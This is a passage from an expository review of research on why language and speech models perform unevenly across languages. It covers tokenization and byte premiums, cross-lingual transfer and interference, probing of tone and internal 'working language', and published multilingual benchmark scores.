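The experiment is good evidence that the usual tokenizer makes inflection harder to model than it needs to be. It doesn't show that a better tokenizer would remove the difficulty, since half the languages still did better with BPE than with characters, and the correlation with Morfessor was still substantial. It also doesn't explain why the character-level models of Cotterell and colleagues struggled with inflection. Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few outliers, especially Finnish, produced the correlation in those models.

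### Shared vocabularies and byte budgets

Each tokenizer in these experiments learned from one language. A multilingual model normally has one vocabulary for all its languages, and its tokenizer often learns that vocabulary mostly from English text. If 90 per cent of the text is English and 1 per cent is Swahili, a letter pair that makes up one in 200 pairs in the English text occurs 4,500 times in every million pairs overall, while an equally common pair in the Swahili text occurs 50 times. BPE will merge the English pair much earlier, and the same happens with longer pieces at each later step. By the time the vocabulary is full, common English words have their own tokens and most Swahili words do not.

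Words in the remaining languages are split into more pieces, and the pieces are less useful. Such a tokenizer might keep "houses" whole but cut Finnish *taloissa* ("in the houses") into *tal*, *ois* and *sa*, which match neither the noun *talo* nor the ending *-ssa*. The model then has to learn what the ending means from fragments that vary from word to word. More pieces also mean less content for the same number of tokens. If an English sentence takes 10 tokens and its translation takes 25, one billion tokens hold 100 million sentences of English but only 40 million of the other language. The model can also use proportionally less preceding text when it makes a prediction.

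Developers sometimes measure training text in bytes instead, but the same number of bytes also holds different amounts of text in different languages. UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a character in Chinese or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. One billion bytes therefore hold about one billion English letters but only about 333 million Devanagari characters. The loss of content is usually somewhat smaller, because a Devanagari consonant includes a vowel unless the spelling marks otherwise. The greeting *namaste* takes seven bytes in Latin letters and 18 in Devanagari, or 2.6 times as many.

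Multi-byte scripts also use up the tokenizer's merges. A tokenizer that starts from bytes needs two merges to assemble a Devanagari character and none for an English letter. Shani and colleagues note that some tokens end in the middle of a character, so unrelated characters can share a token only because their codes share a byte.

A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs divided by the number English needs for the same content, and it can be as high as 5. A corpus with equal bytes per language therefore has too little content in languages with high byte premiums. A language with a premium of 3, for example, gets a third as much content as English.

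### Tests with equal amounts of content

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested whether tokenizers or byte premiums explain the performance gap between agglutinative and fusional languages. They first confirmed the gap using 1,989 monolingual models that Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) had trained for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* The models cover 252 languages with matched numbers of tokens. Agglutinative languages had higher perplexity even after Arnett and Bergen controlled for model size, the amount of text and language family.

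Tokenization explained little of the gap in perplexity between agglutinative and fusional languages. Arnett and Bergen measured how often tokenizers for 22 languages cut words at the boundary between stem and ending. The tokenizers did this more often in agglutinative languages (66 per cent) than in fusional ones (53 per cent), the opposite of what we would expect if poor segmentation caused the gap. Agglutinative languages also needed 3.5 per cent more tokens for the same translated text, but neither measure correlated with perplexity. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10 per cent for language type. Each tokenizer was trained on a single language, however, so these results do not apply to multilingual tokenizers, where English takes up most of the vocabulary.

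The gap was smaller in another set of models, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen conclude that morphological type does not make a language harder for a model to learn, and that the amount of data accounts for the differences.

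The test can't show this, because a gap of 8 per cent remained and failing to detect a difference does not establish that there is none. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Arnett and Bergen give a probability of 0.077 for a gap of this size arising by chance, but their *t* value of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.24. Both figures are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) object to the design of Arnett and Bergen's tests. The tests of tokenizer boundaries, token use and data size covered 22, 53 and 149 languages respectively, and only three languages appear in all of them. The models with scaled data also had larger vocabularies and tokenizers trained on more text, so any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. A clean test would train two models per language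 that differ only in whether their data was scaled.

The boundary test also counted only one boundary per word. The Turkish word *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı*, so a tokenizer that splits it into *araba* and *ları* gets a perfect score despite missing the boundary between *-lar* and *-ı*. When Poelman and colleagues scored every boundary in 13 languages, neither type of language consistently scored higher.

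They also doubt that perplexity can be compared across languages at all, even when the texts are translations of each other. The Spanish for "Do you know how to play chess" can equally be translated as "Can you play chess", and a model may have lower perplexity on one version than on the other. Whether English or Spanish looks harder could then depend on the translator's choice.

They also object that the byte premium partly measures morphology, since agglutinative languages tend to have longer words, which take more bytes. A developer who scales the amount of text by this premium gives these languages extra text to make up for their structure. If the gap then closes, that is useful to the developer, but it doesn't show that structure had no effect. Whether Turkish is "harder" depends on whether one compares equal bytes or equal content.

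Poelman and colleagues propose a different explanation for the gap. The next token should be harder to predict in a language where more different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. The team counted these possible continuations in parliamentary text and found an average of 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. They have not yet tested whether this average predicts model performance.

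### How much of the gap comes from design

Shani and colleagues reviewed this literature in January 2026 and concluded that gaps between languages "rarely reflect intrinsic modeling complexity". They blame tokenizers and encodings that make text longer in some languages, unequal exposure during training, and interference between languages that share one model's parameters.

The studies that Shani and colleagues cite support a weaker claim than the one they make. Park and colleagues reduced the effect of inflection by splitting words differently, but they still concluded that morphology matters. Shani and colleagues cite Arnett and Bergen as evidence that the effect weakens once researchers control for tokenization or exposure, but in that study the tokenizer measures explained almost nothing and only the scaled data helped. They also cite it for the claim that the effects of a large vocabulary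 weaken, which Arnett and Bergen did not measure. Finally, they list head-POS entropy, a measure of grammatical uncertainty, among the good predictors of difficulty, whereas Mielke and colleagues found that it predicted nothing.

So design choices clearly widen the gaps between languages, and changing them often narrows those gaps. No one knows whether an ideal design would leave any gap, but it probably would, since languages differ in what they require speakers to express. Some require speakers to mark how they know what they are reporting, which is optional in English, and even a perfect model would need bits to encode that. But nobody has shown that such differences are large, and a difference of a few per cent in bits would matter much less to most under-resourced languages than their lack of text.

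The part of the gap that comes from design is the hidden dependence on language structure that Bender predicted. BPE gives its longest tokens to whichever language dominates the sample, and UTF-8 gives its shortest codes to the letters of English. Applying BPE and a byte budget in the same way to every language therefore favours some languages over others, even though neither contains a rule about English, just as the n-gram formula did not. Park and colleagues' results with hand-written rules also support Bender's view that linguistic knowledge can make a method less dependent on English.

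This is a problem with the method, though, not with the variety of languages in pre-training. Adding twenty new types of language to a corpus would not shorten the encoding of Devanagari, and would change the vocabulary only if the new languages made up a large enough share of the text. Measuring the effect of the languages themselves requires separate experiments.

### Adding other languages to the training text

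Chang and colleagues ran the largest set of these experiments. In addition to their one-language models, they trained 8,454 multilingual ones. Each was trained on one million to one billion tokens of a target language, plus 10 million to one billion tokens split equally among ten other languages. These ten were either the most similar to the target or the least similar, judged by syntax, geography and vocabulary. The target language kept the same tokenizer in every model, which removes the shared-vocabulary problem from the comparison.

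They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that a one-language model would need to perform equally well. For a language with one million tokens of its own, adding 100 million tokens of similar languages helped as much as adding 33 per cent more of its own text. Adding dissimilar languages instead helped as much as 22 per cent more. These figures are for the largest models, with about 46 million parameters. Smaller models gained less.

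Adding other languages helped, but it took 100 million tokens of them to replace about 330,000 tokens of the target, or roughly 300 to one. Because 330,000 tokens is only a few books, collecting any untapped written material in the target language would be worth more than adding related languages. Two-thirds of the gain came from languages chosen for being unlike the target, so most of what transferred did not depend on similarity.

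The similarity of the added languages still mattered. Chang and colleagues found that syntactic similarity alone explained 24.2 per cent of the variation in performance, and that adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4 per cent. This result comes closer to isolating an effect of language type than anything in the speech experiments, although syntactic similarity may partly reflect shared language family.

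Languages with plenty of text did worse when text from other languages was added. For those with one billion tokens of their own, another billion from other languages had the same effect as discarding 63 per cent of their text in the largest models and 88 per cent in the smallest. In most of these comparisons, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, which Chang and colleagues call surprising and do not explain. They attribute the overall loss to limited capacity, because it was smaller in larger models. Even their largest models were far smaller than released ones, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for those.

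### Interference between languages

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages. If raising a parameter improves predictions in Turkish but worsens them in Vietnamese, training on both languages pushes it back and forth, and it settles at a value that suits neither. Researchers call this interference. They use the term "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of performance in each language as a developer adds more languages. Shani and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 by Zirui Wang and others as evidence that such conflicts are common when a model trains on distant languages together.

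Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured interference in much larger models. Their study covers 774 training runs with up to eight billion parameters, on web text in more than 400 languages. To score the effect of a source language $s$ on a target language $t$, they trained a two-billion-parameter model on equal parts of both and compared it with a model trained only on the target:

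$$\text{score}(s \to t) = -\frac{\sigma - 2d}{d}$$

Here $d$ is 42 billion tokens, the training length of the one-language model, and $\sigma$ is the number of tokens the two-language model needs to predict the target language equally well. If $\sigma$ is 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the two-language model has used as much target text as the one-language model, so the source language neither helped nor harmed and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 63 billion and −0.5 if it is 105 billion.

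After normalising the scores, Longpre and colleagues found an average of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Sharing a family also helped. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Indonesian and Malay. But English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language, and Hebrew for 11, so descent cannot be the whole explanation. English may have an advantage partly because its text is more varied, whereas a model has to reread the text of a small language many times. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and predicted the scores for the rest from other training results.

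Across separate training runs, performance on each language fell as the number of languages rose, but it fell less in larger models. A large enough model can therefore learn more languages with little loss in performance on each, which agrees with Chang and colleagues' explanation. A developer who can afford only a small model has to choose the languages more carefully.

### Variety and amount

Longpre and colleagues also wrote a formula that treats text in other languages as a discounted substitute for text in the target language. Leaving out a correction for repeated text, the effective amount of data is

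$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}$$

where $D_t$ is the amount of text in the target language, each $D_i$ is the amount in another major language of the mix, $D_{\text{other}}$ is everything else, and each $\tau$ is the value of a token relative to one in the target language. For example, take a language with one billion tokens of its own, ten billion in a helpful language at a value of 0.1, and 50 billion in other languages at 0.01. Its effective total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 billion.

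They then tested how well versions of the formula predicted results for language mixes they had not used to fit it. The formula explained 64 per cent of the variation when it counted only the target language, 66 per cent when it also counted all other text at a single rate, and 82 per cent when it gave three of the other languages their own rates. The total amount of text in other languages therefore added little to the predictions, but it mattered which languages supplied it.

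Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022), in *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, compared pre-training on varied languages with pre-training on related ones. They trained every model for the same number of steps, on about 200 megabytes of Wikipedia text per language. One series started with English and added Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Spanish and others, up to ten languages. The other added only German, Swedish, Dutch and Danish. They then fine-tuned every model on English and tested it on languages absent from both pre-training and fine-tuning.

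The varied series improved at part-of-speech tagging up to six languages, then levelled off. The related series changed little for most test languages, and only the Germanic, Romance and Uralic ones gained. This is close to the experiment missing for speech, because models with the same number of languages and the same amount of text per language differed only in which languages they had. The varied series did better, though the models were small and each series used only one choice of languages.

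Diverse pre-training languages helped mainly by covering more scripts. Fujinuma and colleagues estimated how much accuracy rose when at least one pre-training language resembled the test language in a given way. A shared script added 6.1 percentage points and a shared family 2.2. Syntactic similarity, measured on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, had an estimated effect of 0.1 points, which was not significant. Adding Russian to the pre-training languages raised accuracy in Bulgarian, which is related and uses the same alphabet, by 31.2 points.

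Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found syntax to be the best predictor. A difference between the tests could explain this. Chang and colleagues' models had at least a million tokens of the target language and a tokenizer made for it, so they could learn its script from its own text. Fujinuma and colleagues' models had no text in the test languages, and a model that has not been trained on a script can make little use of the grammar of a language written in it. When Fujinuma and colleagues continued pre-training on a Bible in the test language, gains appeared that had been absent before. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points in Farsi when Turkish was among the earlier pre-training languages, and by 7.7 points in Hebrew when Greek was, although neither pair is related or shares a script.

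## Probes of what models represent

Researchers can also look for traces of the pre-training languages in a trained model, usually with probes like those in the Dutch experiment. If a probe accurately predicts a property such as a syllable's tone on new examples, the model's representations contain that information in a form that is easy to read out.

A probe can find information in a model's representations that the model doesn't use. The representation of a recording may reveal the speaker's age, even if age has no effect on the transcript. A complex probe can also learn the task itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with baselines. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Causal methods avoid some of these problems by changing the model's internal state and checking whether its output changes.

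### Tone in speech models

English and French are not tonal, so tone is a good test of whether the pre-training language affects what a model represents. Shen and colleagues probed five models, each pre-trained on a single language: English, French, Mandarin, Vietnamese or Cantonese. They ran 30 hours of read Mandarin through each model, averaged the vectors within each syllable, and trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict the syllable's tone. No syllable in the test set had the same consonants and vowels as one in the training set, so the classifier could not memorise which tones go with which syllables.

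For comparison, they trained classifiers on the pitch contour and on standard acoustic features. Every layer of every model, including the English and French models, did better than these baselines. This may be partly because the baselines covered only a short window around the middle of a syllable, whereas a Transformer takes in the whole recording and can compare a syllable's pitch with that of the speaker's other syllables.

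The models trained on tonal languages did better overall. The gap was widest in the final layers, where accuracy fell sharply in the English and French models. But on Vietnamese recordings, the Mandarin model did about as well as the English one, and the Cantonese model was only slightly better. Shen and colleagues suggest that Vietnamese tones depend more on voice quality, such as creakiness, and Mandarin tones more on pitch. If so, "tonal" is too broad a category for predicting transfer, and pre-training on plenty of Mandarin might do little for some other tonal languages.

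The five models differed in more than language. The Vietnamese model was trained on 13,000 hours of audio, compared with about 1,000 for the English, French and Mandarin models, and the Cantonese model had a different architecture and nearly twice as many parameters. A cleaner comparison comes from two models that Shen and colleagues pre-trained, one on English and one on Mandarin, with about 710 hours of audio each. The Mandarin model outperformed the English one most on two pairs of tones, rising versus dipping and high versus falling, which learners of Mandarin also tend to confuse.

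Fine-tuning for transcription made Mandarin tone easier to decode from the Mandarin model and harder to decode from the English one. The same happened with Vietnamese tone in the Vietnamese and English models. English spelling does not mark tone, so training a model to produce it probably discards some of the tone information the model had after pre-training.

Each of those models was fine-tuned on its own pre-training language, but a developer working on an under-resourced tonal language would more likely take an English or multilingual model and fine-tune it on that language. Shen and colleagues cite a case in which Yuan and others fine-tuned an English model to label Mandarin tones. It mislabelled 6 per cent of them, compared with 15.6 per cent for an earlier classifier that used acoustic features on the same dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore make good use of tone information in a model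 pre-trained only on English, at least when labelled data is available.

Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, extended the comparison to consonants, vowels and speakers. They tested English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese models on all four languages and on Thai. Models had an advantage in their own pre-training language for tones and individual sounds, but not for identifying speakers. The advantage began at about the fourth to sixth of the 12 layers and was modest in most cases. It was largest for the Vietnamese model, which also had the most pre-training audio.

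Gubian and colleagues also measured whether the models keep tones, sounds and speakers apart, by checking how close to perpendicular the directions that encode them are. The directions were largely perpendicular, whatever the pre-training language. How well a model separated tones from sounds depended mostly on the test language, and the separation was cleanest for Mandarin and least clean for Thai. Tones and sounds are also more closely linked in Thai words than in Mandarin ones. Gubian and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 learns much the same structure from any language, which would explain why fine-tuning across languages works.

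In the Dutch experiment, a modest gap in representations accompanied a large gap in transcription, so measurements of representations are a poor guide to how badly a mismatch will affect users.

Studies of less studied tonal languages have found similar results. In *Tone recognition in low-resource languages of North-East India*, Gogoi, Kalita and colleagues (2025) used four wav2vec 2.0 models, pre-trained on tonal and non-tonal languages, to recognise tone in Angami, Ao and Mizo. The middle layers were the most useful whichever language the model was pre-trained on. Recognition was best for Mizo and worst for Angami, and they link such differences to the number and type of tones and to dialect.

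### Losing tone when speech becomes symbols

Many newer systems turn speech into a sequence of symbols so that a language model can process it like text. The usual method, K-means, chooses a fixed number of points among the model's vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest point. Osakuade and King (2024), in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?*, measured what this does to tone. They trained classifiers on the original vectors and again on the symbols, using 200 points. These are the F-scores:

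| Model and test language | Vowels, vectors | Vowels, symbols | Tones, vectors | Tones, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English HuBERT, Yoruba | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| XLS-R, Yoruba | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| English HuBERT, Mandarin | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Mandarin HuBERT, Mandarin | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

XLS-R scored only 0.03 higher than English HuBERT on Yoruba tone, although its pre-training included Yoruba and about 20 other tonal languages. Converting the vectors to symbols lowered both models' scores by 0.37. Osakuade and King's Mandarin results support their conclusion that the conversion harms tone more than vowels, but in Yoruba, vowel scores fell slightly more than tone scores.

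Their later study, *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026), is clearer on this point. It uses 500 points and, for Yoruba, the AfriHuBERT model of Alabi and colleagues. In Yoruba, the tone score fell from 0.92 to 0.77, while the vowel score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. In Mandarin, the tone score fell from 0.94 to 0.70. Osakuade and King attribute this to vectors for different vowels lying farther apart than vectors for different tones, so that K-means mostly divides up the vowels. Increasing the number of points from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the Mandarin tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87.

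Clustering twice gave better results. The first round sorts sounds into 50 groups, roughly one per phoneme. The second round subtracts each group's average from its vectors and clusters what remains, where tone stands out more. This raised the tone score to 0.83 in Yoruba and 0.79 in Mandarin without increasing the total number of points. But the method requires the start and end of each sound, which normally takes transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary, and many under-resourced languages have neither. The Yoruba scores may also be too high, because all the Yoruba recordings came from one speaker and so did not include voices of different pitch.

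As with byte-pair encoding, the fault lies in the method, so pre-training on more tonal languages would probably not repair it.

### Pruning XLS-R

Pruning means setting some of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to zero. Developers usually remove the weights closest to zero, since these affect the output least, and many models lose little accuracy when half their weights are removed. The remaining weights form a subnetwork. Storey and colleagues used pruning to study which languages XLS-R relies on when it learns a new one. They fine-tuned the smallest version of XLS-R on one language, pruned 70 to 90 per cent of its weights, and trained the subnetwork on another language.

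They compared subnetworks by their overlap, the number of weights two subnetworks share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random selections of 10 per cent of the weights would overlap by about 5 per cent. Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain that is absent from XLS-R's pre-training, overlapped more with English (84.66 per cent) than with its close relative Spanish (81.01 per cent). Catalan also overlapped more with English (80.84 per cent) than with Spanish (78.75 per cent).

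Storey and colleagues conclude that XLS-R ignores linguistic relationships and builds only on weights learned from the languages with the most pre-training data, above all English. The overlaps between subnetworks are weak evidence for this. Pre-training on 128 languages shaped every weight, so none was learned from English alone. The English subnetwork was the closest of those tested to the subnetwork of XLS-R before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on Asturian also changed the model little, the Asturian and English subnetworks would overlap because both resemble the original model's. Comparing the Asturian subnetwork with the original model's would help distinguish these explanations.

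They also compared character error rates after further training on four languages, two of which, Asturian and Xhosa, are absent from pre-training:

| First fine-tuned on | Weights pruned | English | Spanish | Asturian | Xhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 11.7 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Spanish | 70% | 28.3 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| English | 90% | 31.8 | 28.5 | 33.3 | 23.1 |
| Spanish | 90% | 98.0 | 23.3 | 33.5 | 21.5 |

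At 70 per cent, the English version made fewer errors on all four languages, including Spanish. At 90 per cent, its average error was still much lower (29.2 per cent against 44.1), but only because the Spanish version failed almost completely on English. On the other three languages, the Spanish version had the lower average error, 26.1 per cent against 28.3. The two were level on Asturian, and the Spanish version was slightly better on Xhosa. So the claim that weights from the dominant language always give the lowest error does not hold at 90 per cent.

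A further test at 70 per cent also counts against the claim that the English selection of weights is the best basis for any new language. Storey and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on Spanish and kept the weights in the English subnetwork instead of those in its own. If the claim were true, error rates should have fallen, but they rose from 17.0 to 27.4 per cent on Asturian and from 20.6 to 23.3 per cent on Xhosa. The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that starting from Spanish gave Asturian no clear advantage over starting from English, although Spanish and Asturian are closely related.

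### English as an internal working language

Text models raise a similar question in another form. About 89 per cent of the training text of Llama-2, a model from Meta, was English. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues asked whether such a model works in English internally even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. They used a method called the logit lens. A language model gets its next-token probabilities from its final internal state $h$ by the step

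$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

where $W_U$ is a matrix with one row per token and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step to the state at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer early. When Llama-2 translated from French to Chinese, English words came up on the way. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) summarises this result alongside later work on models trained mainly on Japanese, which fall back on Japanese instead. The internal default therefore seems to follow the training mix.

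Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found the same English-like stage in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, mainly for words that carry much of the meaning. They also used a causal test called steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction. Vectors calculated from English text worked better than those from text in the language the model was reading and writing.

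The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states: the logit lens; the tuned lens, which first corrects each state with an adjustment learned for that layer; and a method that ignores the output words and checks which language's typical states a given state most resembles. On quiz questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens pointed to English much more often than the other two methods did, while the third method tended to favour the language of the question. In Apertus, a model with a more multilingual training mix, all three found little English.

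Each method is biased in a different way. The logit lens depends on an output step that favours English words, the tuned lens may bias its results towards the language of the final answer, and the comparison bases what counts as typical on ordinary text in each language. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the true internal language, so they cannot tell which method is right. They also left out very under-resourced languages.

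*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested this by intervention, using sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. The researchers copied the internal state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in a state from an unrelated sentence. If the control works equally well, the copied state is not supplying the meaning of the sentence.

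In a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3, copying internal states from runs with English output into a failing run began to turn its output into English at layers 15 and 16. States from unrelated sentences did so just as well. From layer 17, the copied states also transferred content. On reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, copying the matching state raised accuracy from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while unrelated states left it near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model chose a particular language other than English only at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order. The internal English looks more like a default setting for the output than a translation of the sentence.

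The same experiments show that a model can hold information at a position without using it there. Qian and Scherrer broke the internal states down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features clearly separated closely related output languages, but changing the state where those features appeared did not change the output language. A probe there would have identified the language, which could have misled researchers into thinking that the model used this information at that position.

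An alternative view is that models work in a shared internal code that belongs to no language. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that models translate by converting a sentence into such a code and then into the target language. If so, translation quality should depend on how well the model handles each of the two languages, with no additional effect from the particular pair. They predicted translation scores for Llama-3.1 from its scores on a knowledge test in each language. This explained 73.9 per cent of the variation, and adding a term that combined the two scores raised the figure only to 74.1.

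That result would also fit a model that translates through English, since quality would depend on one step into English and another out of it. The extra term measured only whether two strong languages reinforce each other, so it would miss an advantage between similar languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. Better evidence comes from training. Fine-tuning on text in a single language recovered much of the improvement that translated documents gave.

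Under either view, a model has to learn to read an under-resourced language into its internal code and to write it back out. Writing seems to be harder, since changing the target language affected Llama's translation scores much more than changing the source language. But the scores are based on matching words, which may make errors in writing more visible than errors in reading.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language. The English model's internal arrangement of sentences partly matched how the Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic models arranged translations of those sentences. The match was closer when the models were trained on more text. Similar internal structure therefore does not prove that languages share anything inside one model. Some of the similarity between languages in multilingual models may arise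 because people write about the same world.

### Shared mechanisms for syntax

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model's internal workings depend on language type. It covers four models and 15 languages, and tests subject-verb agreement, gender agreement between a name and a pronoun, and questions like "what she saw", in which the object moves to the front.

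Take the sentences "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". Boguraev and colleagues searched for a direction $a$ in the model's internal state that carries the difference between singular and plural. They then replaced the singular sentence's value along that direction with the plural one's:

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

where $b$ is the state for the singular sentence, $s$ the state for the plural one, and $a$ has length 1. If the singular sentence measures −1 along $a$ and the plural one 2, the intervention adds $3a$ and leaves everything else in the state alone. If the model now prefers "are", the direction controls agreement. They then used the direction learned from English on Italian, Bulgarian and the other languages.

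The directions worked across languages, and worked much better than controls that paired the sentences with unrelated words or used a direction from a different construction. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Typological distance predicted its strength at all nine sentence positions tested, while model size had no significant effect of its own. Language family alone did not explain the pattern.

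One study of mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages, compared the amount of training text in each language with how much that language shared mechanisms with the others. The correlation was weak for number agreement (0.23) and moved objects (0.20), but strong for gender agreement (0.72). Typological closeness to the other languages was a better predictor in all three cases, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. Each correlation is based on 7 to 13 languages, so the evidence against an effect of training text quantity is weak.

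Twelve of the 15 languages are Indo-European. Typological distance also correlated with the number of related words and shared tokens, so syntax may not be the real cause, though some transfer occurred even between languages with different scripts. The experiment measures how far a model reuses its mechanisms, not how well it performs. A model might develop separate mechanisms for a typologically isolated language with plenty of text, but might not for one with little text. That language would then be disadvantaged by both its isolation and its lack of text, but nobody has tested this.

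### Direct measurements in under-resourced languages

Probing studies that include under-resourced languages find large differences between languages, but the causes are hard to identify. In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained probes in 16 languages to distinguish true from false statements about where cities are. With the larger of two Gemma models, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time in English, German and French, 70 per cent in Tamil and 54 per cent in Oriya. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

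There are several reasons for caution. Li and colleagues translated the statements with Google Translate, which may be less accurate in the weaker languages. Chinese scored only 76 per cent, the same as Hindi, despite having a great deal of text. With the Qwen models, accuracy in some languages was well below 50 per cent, and as low as 33 per cent for Burmese. If the models only lacked the information, accuracy would be near 50 per cent, so something else went wrong. The probe may, for example, have memorised cities that appeared with the opposite answer in the test set.

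Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, tested whether a model represents the same information in the same place for different languages. They trained a probe on English sentences to classify each as being about a city, a language, a food or a landmark, then used it unchanged on other languages in Gemma 4, a 60-layer model. At layer 19, its accuracy was 71 per cent in Danish, 61 in Swahili, 54 in Amharic, 40 in Zulu and 26 in Yoruba, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

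These scores don't follow typology closely. Swahili and Zulu are both Bantu languages with similar grammar, yet their scores are 21 points apart, and Amharic, from another family, scores between them. The amount of training text may explain the order, but Said and Shock could not separate its effect from those of machine translation quality and how the tokenizer splits each language. They also say that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it generates text.

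In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) found that models align languages inconsistently across 31 varied languages. Further training on one language disrupted the alignment in the early layers, so a developer who fine-tunes for a single under-resourced language may lose some of the benefit that other languages provide. Freezing those layers during training preserved the alignment and improved transfer to other languages.

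Grammatical tests measure a model's own preferences, so their results don't depend on what a probe can read. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave models pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one correct and one with a wrong ending, and checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They sorted the languages into four groups by amount of web text. Averaged over the largest models from six families, before any training to follow instructions, accuracy was 65 per cent in the group with the least text, where guessing would give 50, then 83 and 94 in the next two groups and 98 in the group with the most.

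The test method also affected the results. When Chen and Jumelet asked the same models directly which sentence was correct, average accuracy over all languages fell from 82 to 70 per cent. A short introduction in the language of the test raised it to 84, and the gain was larger for languages with little text. The models therefore had some grammatical knowledge that a bare comparison of probabilities missed. The lowest group also contains extinct languages such as Gothic, so its average may not represent living under-resourced languages well.

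## Comparisons of released systems across languages

On Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests, open models scored 33 percentage points higher in the languages with the most web text than in those with the least. The strongest commercial models now have much smaller gaps, at least in the languages whose scores their developers publish.

### Current scores

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of developer documentation, lists Global-MMLU scores for current Claude models in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Five of those languages appear below, with older models for comparison. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models.

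| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Hindi | 80.1 | 92.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 72.9 | 90.4 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 64.7 | 78.3 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 46.1 | 52.7 | 87.0 | 80.3 | 98.5 |

Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models in August 2025, scored 19.7 points lower in Yoruba than in English. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the gap is 1.5 points. The gap is closing, but the table probably exaggerates how fast. The figures for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 come from two earlier versions of Anthropic's page, which used a different translation of MMLU, and the current models were also run with reasoning set to maximum effort. On the older test, the Yoruba score rose only from 46.1 for Haiku 3.5 to 52.7 for Haiku 4.5, so some of the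 later jump to 87.0 may come from the new test and settings.

Reporting results as percentages of the English score can also make a gap look smaller than it is to a user. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90 per cent of the English questions correctly, a relative score of 87.0 per cent means it answers 78.3 per cent correctly in the other language, and its error rate more than doubles, from 10 to 21.7 per cent. MMLU tests only whether a model can read a question and pick an answer. Writing good Yoruba is probably harder, as Brinton and colleagues' translation results suggest.

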